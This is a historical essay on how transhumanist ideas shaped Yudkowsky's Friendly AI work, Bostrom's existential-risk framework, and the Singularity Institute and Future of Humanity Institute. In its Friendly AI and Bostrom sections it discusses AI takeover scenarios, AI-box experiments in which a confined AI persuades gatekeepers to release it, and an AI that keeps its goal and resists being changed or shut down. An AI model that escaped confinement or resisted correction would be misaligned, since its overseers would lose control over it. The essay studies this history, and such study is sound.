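Although he greatly feared nanotechnology, he did not try to slow it down, and he defended this with a principle he called Nonsuppression. Some transhumanists thought that nanotechnology would save the world and AI would destroy it, and he argued that if each camp tried to ban the other's technology, both would lose to less thoughtful people. He expected a ban in the democracies to hand the technology to worse governments, and a law against nanotechnology to soon grow into a law against AI. He also doubted that he knew enough to overrule the people developing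 it. Most of these points apply to any new technology, and he admitted that Singularitarians had inherited their hostility to suppression before they had arguments for it.

In the same document, Yudkowsky considered the possibility that any superintelligence would exterminate humanity. Even then, he wrote, creating one "might still be a goal that all of humanity could share", because dying to make something better was less pointless than dying of old age.

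### The Singularity Institute

The plan called for a non-profit to pay for the work. According to the *Timeline of Machine Intelligence Research Institute*, a reference page on the website Timelines, Yudkowsky founded the Singularity Institute for Artificial Intelligence on 27 July 2000 with Brian Atkins, who provided its first money, and Sabine Stoeckel, who soon became Sabine Atkins. All three came from the Extropians list. In *Introducing another Atkins*, Sabine Atkins (2000) told the list that she had subscribed since the end of 1998 and had met her husband there. She was also a member of the Extropy Institute.

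That September, Vita-More asked on the list whether the new institute meant to do research on the Singularity or to "exercise a belief system". Yudkowsky replied, "Neither. We're here to build the superintelligence." He added, without mentioning safety, that the founders' analysis showed that this course was much more promising than any other and that time was valuable.

The institute's tax returns for 2000 to 2006 give its purpose as "Create a Friendly, self-improving Artificial Intelligence". But American charities file each return after the year it covers, so the word "Friendly" is poor evidence of what the founders intended in July 2000. By the spring of 2001 the emphasis had changed. When the institute announced its new tax-exempt status, it said it was analysing "goal architectures for benevolence" and beginning to promote them to others, according to the Foresight Institute's *Singularity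 Institute receives tax-exempt status*.

### The first doubt

Yudkowsky's fullest account of how his mind changed is a series of blog posts from the autumn of 2008, but it needs checking. He wrote the posts to teach lessons about reasoning, using his younger self as the bad example. In *My Naturalistic Awakening* (2008) he warned that he could not bear to reread his old writing and was unsure of the order of events, or even the year. The collected version also includes later edits, since it calls the institute MIRI, a name it took only in 2013.

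Yudkowsky's later account of his starting point is accurate. In *The Sheer Folly of Callow Youth* (2008), he reconstructed an argument from 1997 that closely matches the one he posted in December 1998 for building a superintelligence whether or not life has a meaning. He thought his central mistake had been to assume that an argument that could persuade any mind would be the same thing as what humans mean by "right". Nothing guarantees that such arguments exist, or that they would favour anything humans value.

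Yudkowsky's first doubt came in 2000 and, as he remembered it, had little to do with danger. In *That Tiny Note of Discord*, Yudkowsky (2008) recalled noticing that some people might want an AI to spare their lives even if life turned out to have no meaning. Those people would have a reason to oppose his project and support a rival that respected their wish. One of them was probably Brian Atkins, who was funding the institute. Yudkowsky felt that Atkins, who was helping him out of altruism, should not come to regret it. He therefore set out to design a fallback morality for the AI to use if it found no objective one.

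He had regarded this as a small repair to a sound theory. But writing a fallback morality required deciding what a program would have to contain, a question he had avoided while he expected the machine to discover morality for itself. By his own account, his motive did not matter much, and working on the problem changed him.

In April 2001 Yudkowsky revised the *Singularitarian Principles* and added that he had once been sure that superintelligent meant "super-ethical". He still marked this "probably true", but he no longer knew whether a superintelligence's ethics would look like kindness to humans. He wrote that if no objective morality existed, he would choose endless growth for every human being. The revision supports the account of this hedge that he gave seven years later.

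### Creating Friendly AI

The institute published the nearly book-length *Creating Friendly AI 1.0* (Yudkowsky, 2001) on 15 June 2001. In it, Yudkowsky used "Friendly AI" to mean systems that benefit humans and do not harm them, once advanced enough to make plans in the real world. Drexler and Goertzel both provided praise for the opening pages.

Much of the text is an argument against imagining AI as a kind of person. Yudkowsky asked what would happen if someone punched an AI on the nose. A human's blood races and fists close before any thought occurs, because ancestors who hit back suffered fewer attacks. An AI has no such ancestors, so a very young one might conclude only that it should not stand there again. One that knew more about people might infer that the attacker intended the damage, and politely ask him to stop wanting it. To decide to retaliate, it would have to work out that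 the attacker was opposed to it as a whole, that people change their behaviour when they expect a blow in return, and that hitting back was worth the trouble. He also saw selfishness and political rebellion as products of human evolution that nobody should expect to appear in a machine on their own.

This removes the robot uprisings seen in films, but it does not make AI safe. Yudkowsky's example was an AI that controls a city's traffic and values only getting people to their destinations on time. It might run over pedestrians to raise average speeds. It would feel no malice, but it would never have learned that killing pedestrians is bad.

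The argument is weaker for AI that learns from people. Yudkowsky noted in a footnote that an AI would read vast numbers of accounts of people hitting back, and that a fairly stupid one might copy the response from human literature, or try to strangle the attacker or burst into tears. Present-day language models start from human writing, so his idea of AI as a blank slate describes them poorly.

He asked designers to be pessimistic in the way that engineers are. To be cautious, someone forecasting a toll bridge's income assumes few cars, but someone building the bridge assumes an unrealistically large number of heavy trucks. Friendly AI, he argued, should therefore work even if the AI goes from human level to superintelligence in hours, acquires nanotechnology, can hide its thoughts and cannot be switched off. It should also survive "fundamental philosophical errors" by its programmers.

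The last requirement shaped the design. Yudkowsky separated three problems:

- Content: which decisions count as Friendly.
- Acquisition: how an AI learns what is Friendly.
- Structure: how to make an AI that wants to learn it.

He thought that only the structure of the goal system was unique to Friendly AI. Any capable AI must learn facts and skills, and a more intelligent one will learn better if it wants to. A mistake in content is tolerable if the AI recognizes the mistake and corrects it. He therefore proposed that the AI treat its current goals as a best guess about something outside itself, as a scientist treats a theory. A programmer who said "that was wrong" would be giving the AI evidence about what it was trying to do, so the AI would have its own reason to accept the correction.

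This is an early approach to corrigibility, and it answers Yudkowsky's own 1998 objection that an AI would carry its builders' mistakes forward. But the programmers must first give the AI the wish to be corrected, and if they get that wrong, it has no reason to listen when they try to repair it. Yudkowsky did not show how to turn this approach into a working program.

Yudkowsky suggested what he called volition-based Friendliness. The AI should not hurt, kill or alter anyone against their will, and it should try to fulfil people's requests. He imagined a superintelligence that ran all the matter in human space as an operating system runs a computer. People would be free to do as they liked, except that killing or harming someone without permission would be as impossible as breaking a law of physics. The aim would have pleased Extropians because it puts individual choice above nearly everything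 else, but achieving it required a single power stronger than any government. Yudkowsky argued that people rightly fear concentrated power because humans evolved to abuse it, and that a machine without that tendency could hold it safely.

He still hoped that an AI would be wiser than its makers about right and wrong. A "truly perfect" Friendly AI, he wrote, would do the Friendly thing even if every programmer had misunderstood what that was. He said nobody could be sure of the true nature of ethics, and he wanted an AI that could handle any moral question a human could. In 1998 he had expected intelligence alone to lead a machine to the right answer. Now he thought it would also need the right structure, but he still wrote as though there might be a right answer beyond what people valued.

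His policy views had hardly changed either. He considered regulation and relinquishment (giving up a technology altogether) harmful, and recommended selective support for projects that took Friendliness seriously. He later recalled that in 2001 he had still wanted to start programming as soon as the institute had enough money, which is consistent with the institute starting work on the Flare language that July.

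Looking back in 2008, Yudkowsky listed the end of the open-source plan as one of the few effects that his new worry about safety had on his strategy. But in a note he added to *The Plan to Singularity*, he wrote that the institute had dropped open-source development largely because a better understanding of seed AI had made a small private team look sufficient. He had marked large parts of the plan obsolete by September 2000. The change also made the project safer, since fewer people would have the program, but the reason he gave in the note was efficiency.

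### Lethal by default

The decisive change, as Yudkowsky remembered it, came in 2002 and began with a science-fiction story. He had been writing a paper on how natural selection produced human intelligence, and thought of evolution and intelligence as opposites, because evolution is blind and intelligence can look ahead. For the story he invented a device that worked by neither evolution nor intelligence, but by a physical effect that forced a particular outcome, along with whatever earlier events were needed to bring it about. Comparing the device with evolution and the human mind, he decided that all three push the future into a small part of what is possible. He called anything that does this an optimization process.

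The idea mattered because it removed the assumption that an intelligent machine would also be wise. People who think of a mind as pursuing goals easily suppose that it might reflect on them and choose better ones, but nobody expects that of a physical device that forces outcomes. Yudkowsky now pictured an AI as a model of which actions lead to which results, combined with a utility function, a rule for scoring the results. With a different utility function, the same machine would steer the world toward a different outcome, and no amount of intelligence would make it prefer kindness. Bostrom had made the same point in December 1998, when he argued that knowing what is good is separate from caring about it.

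He then looked again at the AI he had designed in 1997 and concluded that it would have wiped out humanity for no purpose. As far as the design made sense, the AI would have turned everything within its reach into general-purpose tools, such as computers with no programs to run and stored energy with no use.

Yudkowsky (2008), in *The Magnitude of His Own Folly*, dated this conclusion to late 2002. He reasoned that only a tiny share of possible AI designs would be good for people, so anyone who built a powerful AI without knowing exactly how to arrive at one of those designs should expect to fail. Until then, he wrote, he had admitted that an AI might go wrong without really believing that it could happen to him. Now he saw that careful people with good arguments for taking a risk could still die from it. He wrote, "In that moment of realization, my childhood technophilia finally broke."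 He decided to say that he did not know how to build a safe AI and to stop planning to write one until he did.

Readers of the posts disputed both the theory and the strategy. A commenter called Roko objected that not every mind is an optimization process, and said he had seen no evidence that minds which modify themselves tend to become one. Yudkowsky agreed that humans do not maximise a utility function but said the insight still held. The objection matters because the claim that a carelessly built AI will kill everyone is much stronger for a powerful machine that pursues one fixed goal than for a muddled one with many habits. Shane Legg, who co-founded the AI company DeepMind two years later, thought that solving Friendliness first would take longer than building the first powerful AI, so the cautious group would finish too late to matter. Yudkowsky replied that his rivals' designs would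 be fatal, and that he could not see what the problem required while he was also watching his rivals.

A commenter on the 2008 posts thought the change had happened about a year earlier than Yudkowsky remembered. But Yudkowsky connected it with reactions to his paper on intelligence, and he announced the draft of that paper on SL4 in April 2002. By March 2003 he was describing hostile AIs devoted only to paperclips. If that connection is right, the change happened between those two dates, which fits his memory.

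The documents from the time show a more gradual break than the memoir does. *Creating Friendly AI* already contained the lethal traffic controller, and it discussed an AI that exterminates humanity to gain computing power for a mathematical problem. According to Timelines, Yudkowsky ran his first two "AI box" experiments in March and July 2002. He played an AI confined to a sealed computer, and both people who played its gatekeeper let him out. So he had taken dangerous AI seriously for at least a year. His new belief was that people should expect AI to be dangerous unless they had solved the problem.

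He still wanted to build one. In a December 2002 message he still cited the steady growth of computing power as a reason for the institute to concentrate on AI. The institute cancelled Flare in 2003, which fits the decision not to start programming, but that April he told SL4 that the institute needed "extremely bright programmers", and he hoped to write a book on rationality that would attract them. The institute's tax returns continued to list creating a Friendly AI as its mission for several more years.

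### Coherent extrapolated volition

If a superintelligence would not find the right values by itself, someone had to decide which values to give it. Yudkowsky (2004) offered a new answer in *Coherent Extrapolated Volition*, dated May of that year. He joked that it should stay current until late June, when he planned to have an unexpected insight, then added that the insight had taken two days. He also wrote that "Friendly Really Powerful Optimization Process" would be a more accurate name than AI, which suggests how much the idea of 2002 had changed his picture of the machine.

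Yudkowsky started from the gap between what people ask for and what they want. Suppose Fred wants a diamond and asks for box A, but the diamond is in box B. A helper who knows this would not serve him well by handing over box A. Yudkowsky called the wish behind the request "volition" and then extended the idea to "extrapolated volition", which is what a person would want if they knew more, thought faster and were more like the person they wished to be.

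The AI would work this out for all living people together, including how their wishes would develop if they had more time to grow up in one another's company. It would act only where the results agreed. Yudkowsky named three things that should make it hold back:

- Spread: the prediction is uncertain, so the AI cannot tell which way a person's wishes would go.
- Muddle: the wishes contradict one another.
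- Distance: the conclusion is so far from people's present views that they would find it hard to understand.

It should also require less agreement to prevent something than to bring it about. He wanted this procedure to be only a starting point, which humanity's extrapolated wishes could replace with something better.

In 2001, volition-based Friendliness had centred on individuals and their requests, with the AI as guardian and, where necessary, a better philosopher than its programmers. In the new proposal, the AI predicts what people would conclude and has no moral insight of its own. If humans had evolved to value other things, it would act differently. Yudkowsky also gave a political reason for including everyone. If programmers wrote their own values into the first superintelligence, every other group would have a motive to fight them for control of it. He had worried about such a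 fight in 2000, when he first thought of the fallback morality that had now become the whole plan.

Whether the proposal could work depends mainly on why people disagree. If most moral disagreement comes from ignorance, haste and confusion, then better-informed versions of the same people might agree on a good deal. If some people simply value different things, more knowledge will sharpen the conflict, and an AI that acts only where people agree may do little. Yudkowsky could not know which was true. He also left open how to compute the wishes of billions of improved people, and how to give a machine the goal of acting on them, a problem that remained as he had found it in 2002.

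The institute also changed how it described itself. In 2000 Yudkowsky told Vita-More that it did not exist to do research. Emerson (2004) called it "a nonprofit and community for humane AI research" in the May issue of its bulletin, *The SIAI Voice*.

### What he kept and what he dropped

Yudkowsky remained a transhumanist. In a short 2007 statement he argued that transhumanism is ordinary humanism without exceptions. Nearly everyone agrees that it is good to pull a six-year-old girl off a railway track and to cure a sick man of 45. He saw no reason why this should not also be true for someone of 95, or why a healthy life should become bad at 150. He also argued that if it is good to protect a boy from a disease that would lower his IQ from 120 to 110, it is good to raise his sister's from 110 to 120, if doctors could do so safely. The argument persuades only people who accept that moral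 rules are better without exceptions, and someone might think a long life is good and still see reasons for a limit.

Yudkowsky's statement omits the perpetual progress and practical optimism that More's Principles included among the movement's values. He said only which outcomes would be good if people could reach them, and did not predict that technology would deliver them, so a person can hold this view and still expect the next powerful machine to kill everyone.

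He also still believed, as he had in the 1990s, that a machine could improve itself very quickly, that the first superintelligence might gain overwhelming power, and that a good one would be worth having. He dropped the belief that intelligence brings morality with it. He no longer saw speed as a reason to take risks, and he came to think that openness could be dangerous, although in 2001 he had regarded scientific secrecy as a mark of the wrong side. Above all, he gave up the assumption that technology is good unless someone misuses it. His view of government changed less. In 2008 he still thought that critics of regulation were mostly right about its harms, but he no longer expected science or private industry to do better.

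Yudkowsky went further in 2025, when he and Nate Soares, who became the institute's executive director in 2015, published *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. The book was a New York Times bestseller, and he is now best known for it, according to the biographical entry *Eliezer Yudkowsky*. They argue that developers using present methods cannot choose what a superintelligence will want, so it would kill everyone no matter who built it. They call on governments to stop all attempts to build one. In 2000, Yudkowsky had been ready to move his project to another country to escape a much milder law.

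## How transhumanist hopes shaped the idea of existential risk

While Yudkowsky was rethinking his plans for a superintelligence, Bostrom was working on a way to compare that danger with others, such as nuclear war and engineered viruses. He gave a talk on this at a Foresight Institute gathering in Palo Alto in April 2001. In *Paper Analyzes Human Extinction Scenarios*, he then offered the institute's readers a longer version and wondered whether it might become a Foresight white paper. The paper came out in March 2002 in the *Journal of Evolution and Technology*, which the World Transhumanist Association had started as the *Journal of Transhumanism*. Bostrom thanked Hanson and Brian Atkins of the Singularity Institute, among others, for their comments.

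### Bangs, crunches, shrieks and whimpers

Bostrom, in *Existential Risks* (2002), sorted risks by how many people they affect and how badly. A car theft is personal and endurable, a recession is local and endurable, and genocide is local and terminal, meaning that its victims die or permanently lose most of the life they hoped for. An existential risk is both global and terminal, and its bad outcome would "annihilate Earth-originating intelligent life or permanently and drastically curtail its potential". A ten-year world dictatorship on Nazi lines would be horrible, but it would not be an existential risk, because humanity could recover.

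Extinction needs no explanation, but the second half of the definition depends on what humanity's potential is. Bostrom took his answer from transhumanism. He used "posthumanity" for a society of the long-lived and far more capable people More had described, and his reference for the term was the association's own *Transhumanist FAQ*. He then divided existential disasters into four classes, with names partly inspired by T. S. Eliot's line about the world ending with a whimper:

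| Class | Does posthumanity arise? | What goes wrong | One of his examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bang | No | Intelligent life from Earth dies out fairly suddenly, by accident or attack | Someone releases tiny self-copying robots that eat the biosphere |
| Crunch | No | People live on but can never become posthuman | A world government stops technological progress for good |
| Shriek | Yes | The posthuman world is a very narrow part of what was possible and desirable | One uploaded mind improves itself, takes power and arranges the world to suit itself |
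| Whimper | Yes | The posthuman world gradually and irreversibly loses what people value | Competition drives out everyone who spends resources on anything unproductive |

Transhumanism matters most to the crunch, Bostrom's term for a future in which human life continues but humanity can never become posthuman. If people lived for another million years much as they do now, healthy and at peace but with no new technology, his scheme would count that as an existential disaster, in the same category as extinction, though many people would call it a success. Bostrom accepted this, and wrote that without technology humanity's chances of avoiding existential risks would be "nil". That claim is true by his definition, so it needs no evidence about the world. A reader with a different idea of humanity's potential could keep his definition of existential risk and count far fewer futures as disasters.

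Bostrom listed, as one possible cause of a crunch, a religious or ecological movement that comes to rule the world and uses surveillance or mind control to stay in power. Max More had been writing against opponents of that kind for years. But Bostrom thought crunches much less likely than bangs and told readers not to let crunches dominate their thinking.

Among the shrieks, Bostrom considered the possibility that a desirable posthuman world might be one that includes as many as possible of the people alive today. If so, even a smooth transition in eighty years would be a disaster, because nearly everyone now living would have died first, unless cryonics had preserved them. In a footnote he added that on this view the 150,000 deaths that occur every day would already be part of an existential disaster. Yudkowsky had used the same figure in 2000 as a reason to hurry. Bostrom did not endorse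 the view. He said it rested on a deep problem about what is valuable, which he would not try to solve, and so he left open whether a slow transition could itself be a catastrophe.

Badly programmed superintelligence came fourth in his rough ranking of bangs, after the deliberate misuse of nanotechnology, nuclear war, and the possibility that people are living in a computer simulation that someone will switch off. His example, like one of Yudkowsky's, was a machine that kills people to get computing power for a mathematical problem, and he referred readers to Yudkowsky's work on Friendly AI. He also listed flawed superintelligence as a shriek. The classification is awkward because a superintelligence that kills everyone is itself intelligent life that began on Earth, so by the letter of the definition such life has not been annihilated. The outcome is a disaster because the machine's goals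 are worthless, and the definition does not itself require the beings who realise humanity's potential to be human.

Bostrom's main "whimper" arose from something transhumanists hoped for, minds that could copy and redesign themselves. Human evolution is slow because a generation takes at least fifteen years or so, but uploads and AIs could copy themselves almost at once and choose their own modifications. Minds that spent part of their resources on play or other "hobbies" would lose ground to minds that only worked, and the winners might not even be conscious. A society could protect its hobbyists, for example by taxing everyone else, but any society that didn't would eventually outcompete it. Bostrom concluded that the only remedy might be a singleton, a world order with one highest decision-making power, such as a democratic world government or a friendly superintelligence. He described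 a future in which competition among posthumans destroyed what made becoming posthuman worthwhile, whereas the Extropians had trusted free competition to create order.

### The rule of the okay outcome

Bostrom thought it would be misguided to put the total probability of an existential disaster below 25 per cent, though he called this a subjective opinion and gave no calculation. He argued that even one per cent would deserve serious attention, so his practical conclusions do not depend on the higher figure. People usually learn to manage dangers by trial and error, which cannot work for a disaster that ends the species.

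He therefore proposed a rule of thumb called Maxipok: "Maximize the probability of an okay outcome", where an okay outcome is any that avoids existential disaster. He contrasted it with maximin, which favours the action whose worst possible result is the least bad. Extinction is always possible, if only through some freak event in physics, so the worst result of every action is the same. Maximin would then favour whatever is most enjoyable before the end. Maxipok avoids this because it depends on how likely disaster is. Since crunches count as disasters, following Maxipok means working for a posthuman future as well as for survival.

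His policy advice was less Extropian. He wanted states to regulate dangerous nanotechnology under thorough monitoring, and he thought that if a country refused to join, the others might have to use force against it before it had attacked anyone. The precautionary principle holds a technology back until it is shown to be safe enough. He agreed that people must act on their present best estimate of a risk, but thought stricter versions of the principle, which settle in advance who has to prove what, could easily become simplistic.

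Nick Bostrom did not expect bans to stop technologies with great commercial value, but he thought people could change the order in which technologies arrived. He called for "differential technological development", which meant slowing dangerous technologies and speeding up those that protect against them. Vaccines should come before biological weapons, for example. He wanted to speed up superintelligence too. He wrote that it was dangerous, but that humanity would have to face that danger at some point anyway, and that an early superintelligence could help with all the other risks.

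### Promise and warning in one paper

He returned to this advice in *Ethical Issues in Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (Bostrom, 2003), the paper that made the paperclip example famous. The paper lists technologies that the first superintelligence would probably develop, including ways to end ageing and disease, upload minds, revive cryonics patients and create fully realistic virtual reality. The list includes most of the Extropians' hopes. Bostrom found it hard to think of any problem that a superintelligence could not solve or at least help with.

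Bostrom expected a superintelligence to do research better than any human, and perhaps better than all humans together, so it could cure ageing. The same abilities could also let it defeat any attempt to stop it. He thought that even a machine confined to an isolated computer might talk its way out, and cited Yudkowsky's AI-box games as preliminary evidence. He thought the machine's top goal would determine whether it cured ageing or turned the Earth into paperclip factories.

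Bostrom gave an argument for why the choice of that goal would be permanent:

1. A machine with a clear top goal judges every option by how well it serves that goal.
2. Changing the goal is one of the options.
3. A machine that replaced its goal would afterwards pursue something else, so the original goal would be less likely to come about.
4. The machine will therefore normally keep the goal it has.

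He compared this to friendship, since someone who tries to become a person who wants to hurt you was never your friend. The argument is reassuring if a machine begins with kind aims, but worrying if people get the goal wrong, because he wrote that the paperclip machine would resist any attempt to change its goal. He admitted that the reasoning might not apply to people, who often have no identifiable top goal, and saw this as a reason to give a superintelligence an explicit one. Without it, an AI might change its aims for better or worse, as a person might.

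Bostrom also suggested that, to choose the goal, the designers could ask the superintelligence to estimate how people would judge the possible outcomes if they had better memories, more intelligence and a very long time to think. Yudkowsky proposed a similar idea, extrapolated volition, the following year. Bostrom wanted at least all humans, and probably many other sentient creatures, to get a significant share of the benefits. He worried that the creators might build a machine that served only themselves, or that people would get a "false utopia", which looks desirable beforehand but lacks things essential to human flourishing.

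After these warnings, Bostrom recommended that people build superintelligence "with great care, as soon as possible". He argued that if nanotechnology came first, humanity would have to survive both technologies, whereas a superintelligence that came first could deal with nanotechnology. Yudkowsky had put AI ahead of nanotechnology in his 2000 plan for much the same reason.

The argument works only if superintelligence is about equally dangerous whenever it arrives. If ten more years of research made it much safer, the reduction in risk could easily outweigh the danger from nanotechnology during the wait. Bostrom had made this point himself in a 1998 argument with Yudkowsky. The words "with great care" leave room for this point, but the paper does not say how to trade care against speed.

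### The price of a second's delay

Bostrom (2003), in *Astronomical Waste*, took up that trade in the journal *Utilitas*. He began with what humanity loses by waiting. Stars are shining on empty planets, and an advanced civilisation could use their energy to support people living good lives. He estimated how many such lives the Virgo Supercluster, the large group of galaxies that includes the Milky Way, could hold:

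- It contains about 10¹³ stars (a 1 followed by 13 zeros).
- With advanced nanotechnology, the resources around one star could power 10⁴² computer operations per second.
- A human brain performs at most about 10¹⁷ operations per second.

Multiplying the first two figures and dividing by the third gives 10³⁸ minds that could be simulated at once. If each life lasts about a century, then for every century of delay, 10³⁸ lives never begin. Bostrom put this loss at about 10²⁹ lives a second.

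This number is based on the assumption that a mind in a computer is a person whose life has value, as the transhumanists who hoped to upload themselves generally believed. For readers who doubted this, Bostrom made a second estimate that counted only biological humans. With ten billion people around each star, there would be 10²³ in all, and each second of delay would mean the loss of more than ten trillion lives. Counting digital minds makes the total 10¹⁵ times larger, but even the lower figure is enormous.

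In Bostrom's argument, making space settlement more likely matters more than making it happen sooner. Bringing it forward by one second would still do more good than almost any charity, which seems to favour the Extropians, but humanity might never settle space at all. Bostrom put his reasoning in words, but it can be written as a formula. Let *p* be the probability that humanity succeeds, *T* the time for which the stars last, and *d* the delay. The expected value is then proportional to *p* × (*T* − *d*). Galaxies last for billions of years, while people today could change *d* by only years or decades, so *d* hardly affects the result, whereas any change in *p* changes the expected value by the same proportion.

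If *T* is one billion years, raising *p* from 99 to 100 per cent is worth a delay of 10 million years, and raising it from 50 to 51 per cent is worth nearly 20 million. Bostrom himself wrote that reducing existential risk by one percentage point would justify a delay of over 10 million years. By the same arithmetic, a ten-year pause would be worth it if it improved humanity's chances by one in a hundred million. He concluded that a utilitarian, someone who wants the greatest total well-being, should simply aim to "Minimize existential risk!" But the formula assumes that waiting reduces the total risk. If humanity is likely to destroy itself in the meantime, as Yudkowsky argued in 1998, delay lowers *p* and the same arithmetic supports moving faster.

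In Bostrom's title, "astronomical waste" referred to the loss from humanity expanding late, which he went on to show was smaller than the loss from never expanding. Writers now mostly use the phrase for the loss from never expanding, according to the *Astronomical waste* entry on the EA Forum, the discussion site of the effective altruism movement, which tries to work out how people can do the most good.

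### Whether possible people count

The calculation only works if possible future people count. On this view, the world is worse when someone who could have had a good life is never born, in the same way that it is worse when someone's life goes badly.

The strongest objection is that nobody suffers this loss, because a person who never exists cannot miss anything. Many people think that morality is about treating people well and does not require anyone to create more of them, a position philosophers call a person-affecting view. Bostrom devoted a section of the paper to this view and worked out its implications.

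If nobody alive in 2003 lived to see space settled, extinction would cost each of the six billion people living then about 40 years of life on average. Bostrom placed this terrible loss in the same range as the harm from poverty, hunger and disease. Reducing existential risk would then be one very important cause among several, and people would have to compare them case by case.

Bostrom then turned to the transhumanist hope that some people now alive might survive through a breakthrough against ageing or a Singularity. He argued that technological forecasts have such a poor record that it would be overconfident to put the chance below about one per cent. Survivors might live for billions of years with greatly expanded abilities. He admitted that extra resources might add little to a person's well-being, as Bill Gates does not seem much happier than people with far less money. But he argued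 that if longer life and greater mental powers keep their value as they increase, even a small chance of them is worth an enormous amount to people now living.

If people alive today might live far longer, extinction is worse because it would destroy that chance, and delay is worse because people die of old age while they wait. Someone who holds the person-affecting view therefore has to weigh the risk of extinction against the harm of delay, whereas a total utilitarian should always choose safety. People arguing today over whether to delay AI face the same choice.

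Person-affecting views also have a serious difficulty. Bostrom observed in a footnote that any action with large effects on the future changes who is born, because different couples meet and different sperm fertilise different eggs. On the simple view he was discussing, a policy that left a ruined planet to the people of 2200 would wrong none of them, provided their lives were worth living, since without it they would not have existed. Few people are willing to accept that. This difficulty is a good reason to think that future people count in some way, but it does not show that a universe with 10³⁸ more of them is better by that amount. People who reject Bostrom's total can still have strong reasons to prevent extinction, starting with the fact that it would kill everyone they know.

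### What transhumanists wrote about risk

While Bostrom was using transhumanist ideas to describe risk, the idea of risk was also changing transhumanism, as several versions of the movement's common statement, the Transhumanist Declaration, show. Bostrom sent a draft, *Transhumanist Principles 2.1* (1998), to the Extropians list on 27 March. Only the fifth of its seven clauses mentioned danger, and it listed extinction alongside the loss of "enormous potential benefits" through "ill-motivated technophobia". The third clause stated that people who embraced technology had a better chance of turning it to their advantage than people who tried to ban it. On 8 April, Bostrom announced a finished version as the *Transhumanist Declaration* (1998).

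The 2002 version, which the 2005 printing of *A History of Transhumanist Thought* includes as an appendix, kept both clauses but dropped "enormous" from the benefits and "ill-motivated" from the technophobia.

In March 2009 the board of Humanity+, as the association was now called, adopted a thorough revision of *The Transhumanist Declaration*, which Baily, Sandberg and colleagues first wrote in 1998. The new third clause deals only with danger, warning that people could lose most or all of what they value, in drastic or subtle ways, and that "not all change is progress". The fifth calls for urgent, heavily funded work to reduce existential risks and to preserve life and health. The sixth recognises responsibilities to future generations. The revision drops the earlier complaint about technophobia and the claim that openness works better than prohibition.

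Bostrom's term had therefore entered the movement's statement of principles within seven years. But Humanity+ credits 22 people, including Bostrom, with the original text, so the change may owe more to him than to a general shift among members. In *A History of Transhumanist Thought*, he described existential risk as a central preoccupation only for "some transhumanists" and named Drexler, Yudkowsky and himself.

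In the same history, Bostrom rejected bioethicists' proposal to make inheritable changes to human genes a crime against humanity. But if people became able to build a single thing that could destroy the human race, such as a superintelligent machine, he thought that term could fit anyone who built it without "a thorough risk analysis" and adequate safety features.

### The welfare of artificial minds

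The draft of 27 March 1998 had no clause about the welfare of machines and ended by calling transhumanism politically neutral. Bell, writing as T0Morrow, objected that transhumanists would have to condemn any political movement that banned scientific research. On 30 March, Bostrom replied with new wording that dealt with the objection. Without explanation, he also added support for "the well-being of all sentience", including artificial intellects, animals and possible extraterrestrials. The addition would have suited David Pearce, the association's co-founder, who wanted to use technology to abolish suffering in animals as well as people, but Bostrom did not credit him in the message. The commitment remained in the 2002 and 2009 versions.

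Concern for the welfare of artificial minds did not begin with transhumanists. Harris (2022), in *The History of AI Rights Research*, quotes the philosopher Michael Scriven, who in 1960 imagined "Societies for the Prevention of Cruelty to Robots", and Hilary Putnam, who in 1964 expected the civil rights of robots to become a real problem sooner than people thought. Harris groups transhumanism with effective altruism and longtermism (the view that affecting the far future is a moral priority) as one of about a dozen strands in the subject, alongside science fiction, animal ethics and legal theory. Researchers in different strands often seemed unaware of one another. The association was unusual in including the welfare of artificial minds in its founding statement, when academics rarely discussed the subject at length.

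Bostrom and Yudkowsky later wrote about both the safety and the welfare of machines in *The Ethics of Artificial Intelligence*, a chapter for a Cambridge handbook. They discuss how to keep AI from harming people as it approaches and passes human intelligence. They also ask when an AI would itself have moral status, so that people could wrong it.

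## How transhumanist institutions and money carried AI risk into universities and laboratories

When Bostrom and Yudkowsky wrote their chapter on the ethics of AI, Bostrom was directing a research institute at Oxford and Yudkowsky had no university post. Ough (2025), in *The Anti-Catastrophe League*, says their collaboration brought Yudkowsky's unorthodox ideas into academia. Arguments from the mailing lists also reached new people through rich donors, public conferences, the founders of AI companies and two popular blogs.

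### The Future of Humanity Institute

James Martin, who had made a fortune in information technology, gave the University of Oxford over £70 million in 2005, its largest gift up to then. Julian Savulescu, a philosopher interested in human enhancement, had told Bostrom that Martin meant to fund research on the future, and Bostrom put his case to the university's fundraisers. Staff later said that Bostrom won Martin over at dinner by explaining existential risk and transhumanism. Ough found only second-hand versions of this story, because Martin died in 2013 and Bostrom can no longer tell the dinners apart.

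A small part of the gift paid for Bostrom's Future of Humanity Institute (FHI), which began in 2005 with three years of funding. Martin's support came to £1.3 million between 2006 and 2012, according to the institute's final report, *Future of Humanity Institute 2005-2024* (Sandberg, 2024). Until 2016, 60 per cent of FHI's money came from the Oxford school that Martin had endowed, 20 per cent from the insurer Amlin and 20 per cent from private donors. Unlike the Singularity Institute, FHI did not depend on supporters from the transhumanist movement.

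FHI's early staff had closer ties to the movement. Sandberg, a Swede and an Extropian like Bostrom, interviewed in July 2005 and started work the following January. He and Bostrom lodged with the moral philosopher Derek Parfit. Ough also counts Drexler among the early hires, but Sandberg says Drexler arrived in 2011, six years after FHI was founded. Hanson was a research associate. Toby Ord, a computer scientist turned philosopher, came from outside the movement and cared most about global poverty.

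FHI's first research followed the Extropians' hopes more than their fears. From 2006 to 2008 the European Union paid it to study the ethics of cognitive enhancement, the use of technology to improve memory or thinking. In 2007 it held a workshop on uploading, under the more academic name "whole brain emulation", and a year later Sandberg and Bostrom published a technical roadmap for it. FHI had only three salaried researchers besides Bostrom, and Sandberg recalls that they sometimes took on less relevant work to pay the bills. In 2008 Bostrom and the astronomer Milan Ćirković also edited *Global Catastrophic Risks*, a book on threats from asteroids to nanotechnology, and FHI held a conference on the subject at which Yudkowsky spoke.

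FHI moved to AI because of a book Bostrom began in 2009. He planned it as a book about existential risk in general, but the chapter on AI became so long that he made it the whole book. Around 2010 FHI's researchers also decided that enhancement was likely to matter much less over the coming years than AI or global catastrophes. Ough connects the change with the revival of AI research in the early 2010s. Sandberg's dates suggest that Bostrom's argument came first, since his chapter was already growing before the striking image recognition results of 2012. In January 2011 FHI held its first conference on AI and circulated an early manuscript of the book. In 2011 and 2012 it hired Stuart Armstrong and Daniel Dewey to work on technical AI safety.

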